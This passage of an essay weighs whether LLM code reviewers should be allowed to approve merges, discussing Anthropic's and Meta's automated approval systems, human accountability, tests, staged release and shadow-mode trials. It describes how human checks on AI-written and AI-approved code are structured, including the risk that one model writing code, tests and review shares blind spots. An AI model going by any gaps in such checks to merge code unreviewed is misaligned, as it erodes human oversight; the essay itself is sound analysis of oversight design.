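| The LLM reviews too, and people find half of what they used to | 20 |
| The LLM reviews too, and people search as well as before | 14 |

At these rates, replacing human reviewers with the LLM reduces escaped faults whenever people catch less than about 76% of them. In experiments, human reviewers found roughly half of the known defects, so replacement could well reduce the total. But different faults would escape, including some that a person would have noticed. Adding the LLM to human review lets fewer faults escape than replacement does, even if the human reviewers become much less thorough. The calculation assumes that authors fix every bug the LLM reports, and that the LLM catches undiscovered bugs, which may be harder to find,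 at the same rate as known ones.

If a repository requires one approval and Copilot's counts, Copilot can replace the human reviewer. A team that raises the requirement to two when it enables Copilot's approvals still needs at least one person to approve each change.

### Automating most approvals

The best case for automating approvals starts with the volume of code. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. People cannot read that much code line by line. Wang argues that a team should ask what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it, instead of whether a person read it.

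Claude writes about 90% of the code in the repository for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Several agents search each change for bugs, others vote on the findings, and a separate agent reviews security. A classifier then decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals. The team aims for most changes to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

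This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that LLM approval is as safe as human approval. Anthropic sells the reviewer, there was no comparison group, and the models and other checks could also have improved over those months. The number of reverts matters as well as the share of merges reverted. If merges had exactly doubled and that share had fallen by 40%, the team would have made 20% more reverts.

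In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in this process is the same model, so the votes may share blind spots. Paddo's logs contain 51 reviews in which a model from another company examined a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of them found a serious bug. Several reviews often covered the same change, so the serious bugs came from only about ten changes. Authors had also edited some of the code between the two reviews, and paddo treats the figures as rough. A second Claude review might have found some of the same bugs, but the logs had none for comparison.

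Even the Claude Code team automates only some approvals. As paddo notes, a person must approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the test configuration, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

### Approving only low-risk changes

Many changes are routine, so a team could let an LLM approve those and save people's attention for the rest. Meta has tried this on by far the largest scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

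A change written by an AI agent must pass several checks before RADAR merges it. Fixed rules exclude open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or 50% for sources with a good record. Finally, an LLM reads the code and must classify every edit as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Approved changes wait for a set time before they merge, so someone can still reject them.

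The rules for code written by people are stricter in one respect, since only the safest 5% of changes qualify by default. Some of those can merge immediately and get a human review afterwards, while others need no human review.

At Meta, changes reviewed by RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. But RADAR selected these changes for being safe, so they should fail less often whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about one thirteenth of the flagged group's rate, even if the reviews made no difference. The results therefore show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely fail, but not how many faults the LLM caught or whether people would have caught more.

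Risk is also hard to judge in advance. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), from a large technology company, reports that a small fraction of changes cause severe incidents, through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or misconfiguration. The discount change would look safe by many measures, because it alters one line and passes every test. A risk model would have to detect that the billing code depends on that line.

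In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) recommends considering what happens if the change fails, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A team can answer these questions without predicting whether the change is faulty. If a failure would do little harm, the team can accept an LLM's approval even without knowing the LLM's error rate precisely.

### Keeping the final approval human

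Pereira and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers should assist people rather than gate merges, because the best systems in their benchmark found only about a third of the known defects. The two strongest models did better on severe defects but found fewer than half of them. An approver with a recall of one third that accepted every change whose bug it missed would let through about 67 of the 100 faults in the example above.

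Human reviewers miss many bugs too, so low recall alone does not settle whether an LLM's approval should count toward a merge. The models in that benchmark were also weaker than Claude Opus 5. A better argument for requiring human approval is that people and LLMs miss partly different bugs, so using both catches more. This holds only if the person still searches the change for bugs.

Supporters of automated approval argue that people often don't review changes closely. In the large projects that Gön and colleagues studied, nearly two thirds of pull requests went through review without a comment, and Anthropic's customers told the company that many changes get only a skim. The analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers and found that the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% as their teams adopted more AI. Osmani, who reports this figure, notes that Faros sells products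 in this market.

This reply weakens the claim that human approval is safe but does not show that an LLM's approval is safer. If reviewers skim simple changes but read risky ones closely, their average diligence understates what they contribute on the risky ones. If they approve almost everything unread, a team would lose few catches by replacing them, but it could gain more by moving their time from routine changes to risky ones.

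### Whether approval needs a person who can answer for it

In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that review is a social process and doesn't exist to catch bugs. Experienced members show newcomers the team's tools and habits, newcomers question those habits, and a reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake can propose a test that prevents it. Glyph would leave bug-catching to automated tests and other deterministic tools, because people tire, overlook what they aren't looking for and stop noticing repeated errors.

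Glyph calls LLMs "not social actors" and argues that a team therefore cannot rely on code review to inspect their output. An LLM does not learn from a reviewer's feedback as a colleague does. Glyph writes about LLMs that write code, but the argument extends to LLMs that review it. A human approver can explain a decision months later, help repair any damage and be more careful next time. An LLM's approval provides none of this, even if the LLM finds more bugs.

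Human reviewers catch a substantial share of bugs, so Glyph goes too far in treating finding bugs as outside the purpose of review. Teams can also correct an LLM reviewer without relying on its memory. According to paddo, Anthropic turns each past incident into a test case and rejects any change to the reviewer's model, tools or instructions that does not improve its score.

A team can hold the author, rather than the approver, responsible for whatever the author merges. But when one agent writes a change and another approves it, no person has clearly accepted responsibility unless the team names one in advance.

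Shared knowledge is harder to preserve. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That may work while agents can search and explain the code, but the team will depend on those agents when something breaks. People could still read a sample of merged changes to learn how the system works, without delaying every merge.

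### Tests, staged release and rollback

Other safeguards can stop a bug that the reviewer approved. A test that enters a mistyped discount code would expose the shop's bug. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, could also find it. For example, if the developers had declared their functions' return types, a type checker could report that the billing code might subtract `None` from a number. Unlike an LLM, these tools give the same result each time, but they find only the kinds of problem that someone has set them up to find.

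Two sound changes can also fail together. For example, one developer might change what `discount_for` returns while another adds a new use of it. A reviewer cannot account for code that is added after the approval. The Claude Code team uses a merge queue, which reruns the tests on the latest version of the codebase with the new change applied.

After the merge, a staged release limits how many people a fault can harm. The Claude Code team hides new features behind switches, tests them with Anthropic's employees, and then releases them gradually. If the shop sent its new version to 1% of customers first, it would probably notice the checkout crashes before most customers ran into them, and could then roll back to the previous version.

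These measures work best for faults that cause obvious failures soon after release. Rolling back a change will not recover leaked passwords, and a small error in customers' bills may go unnoticed for weeks. Human review is therefore most valuable for changes whose harm would be slow to appear or impossible to undo. The measures may also miss the same faults as the LLM reviewer, particularly if one model wrote the code, its tests and the review.

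### Measurements before extending approval rights

A team can record an LLM's verdicts for a while before letting any of them count toward a merge. Claude's observe mode and cubic's "shadow mode" are meant for such trials. The LLM's verdict should stay hidden until the human reviewer has decided, so that the team can see what each would have caught alone.

Few changes in a short trial will turn out to be faulty, so the team also needs a test set of past changes, some known to be faulty and some sound. The faulty ones could be changes that caused incidents or were reverted. For each change, the team could restore the codebase to its state at the time and ask the LLM whether it would approve the change.

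Showing that an LLM rarely accepts faulty changes takes a large sample. Even if it rejects all of 300 representative faulty changes, its false-acceptance rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. The same arithmetic applies to Meta's rule that an automated source of changes must go 60 days without an incident. A source that merges 10 changes a day would merge 600 in that time, and 600 changes without an incident are compatible with an incident rate of up to 0.5%. Meta caps each source's daily merges, at up to 2,000 for those with established records. At 2,000 changes a day, a 0.5% rate would mean 10 incidents daily, so a team should raise such limits gradually and keep counting incidents.

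Once approvals count, the team should track the number of reverts and incidents, and their share of changes, at each level of risk. Wang's team also measures how many human approvals each change needs and how long it waits for a person, and treats reverts and incidents as limits on how far it can reduce either. A random sample of approved changes should still get a full human review, because reverts and incidents reveal only faults that someone has noticed. The team should repeat the test on known faults whenever the vendor changes the model or the way it combines reviews, because the earlier error rates may no longer apply.
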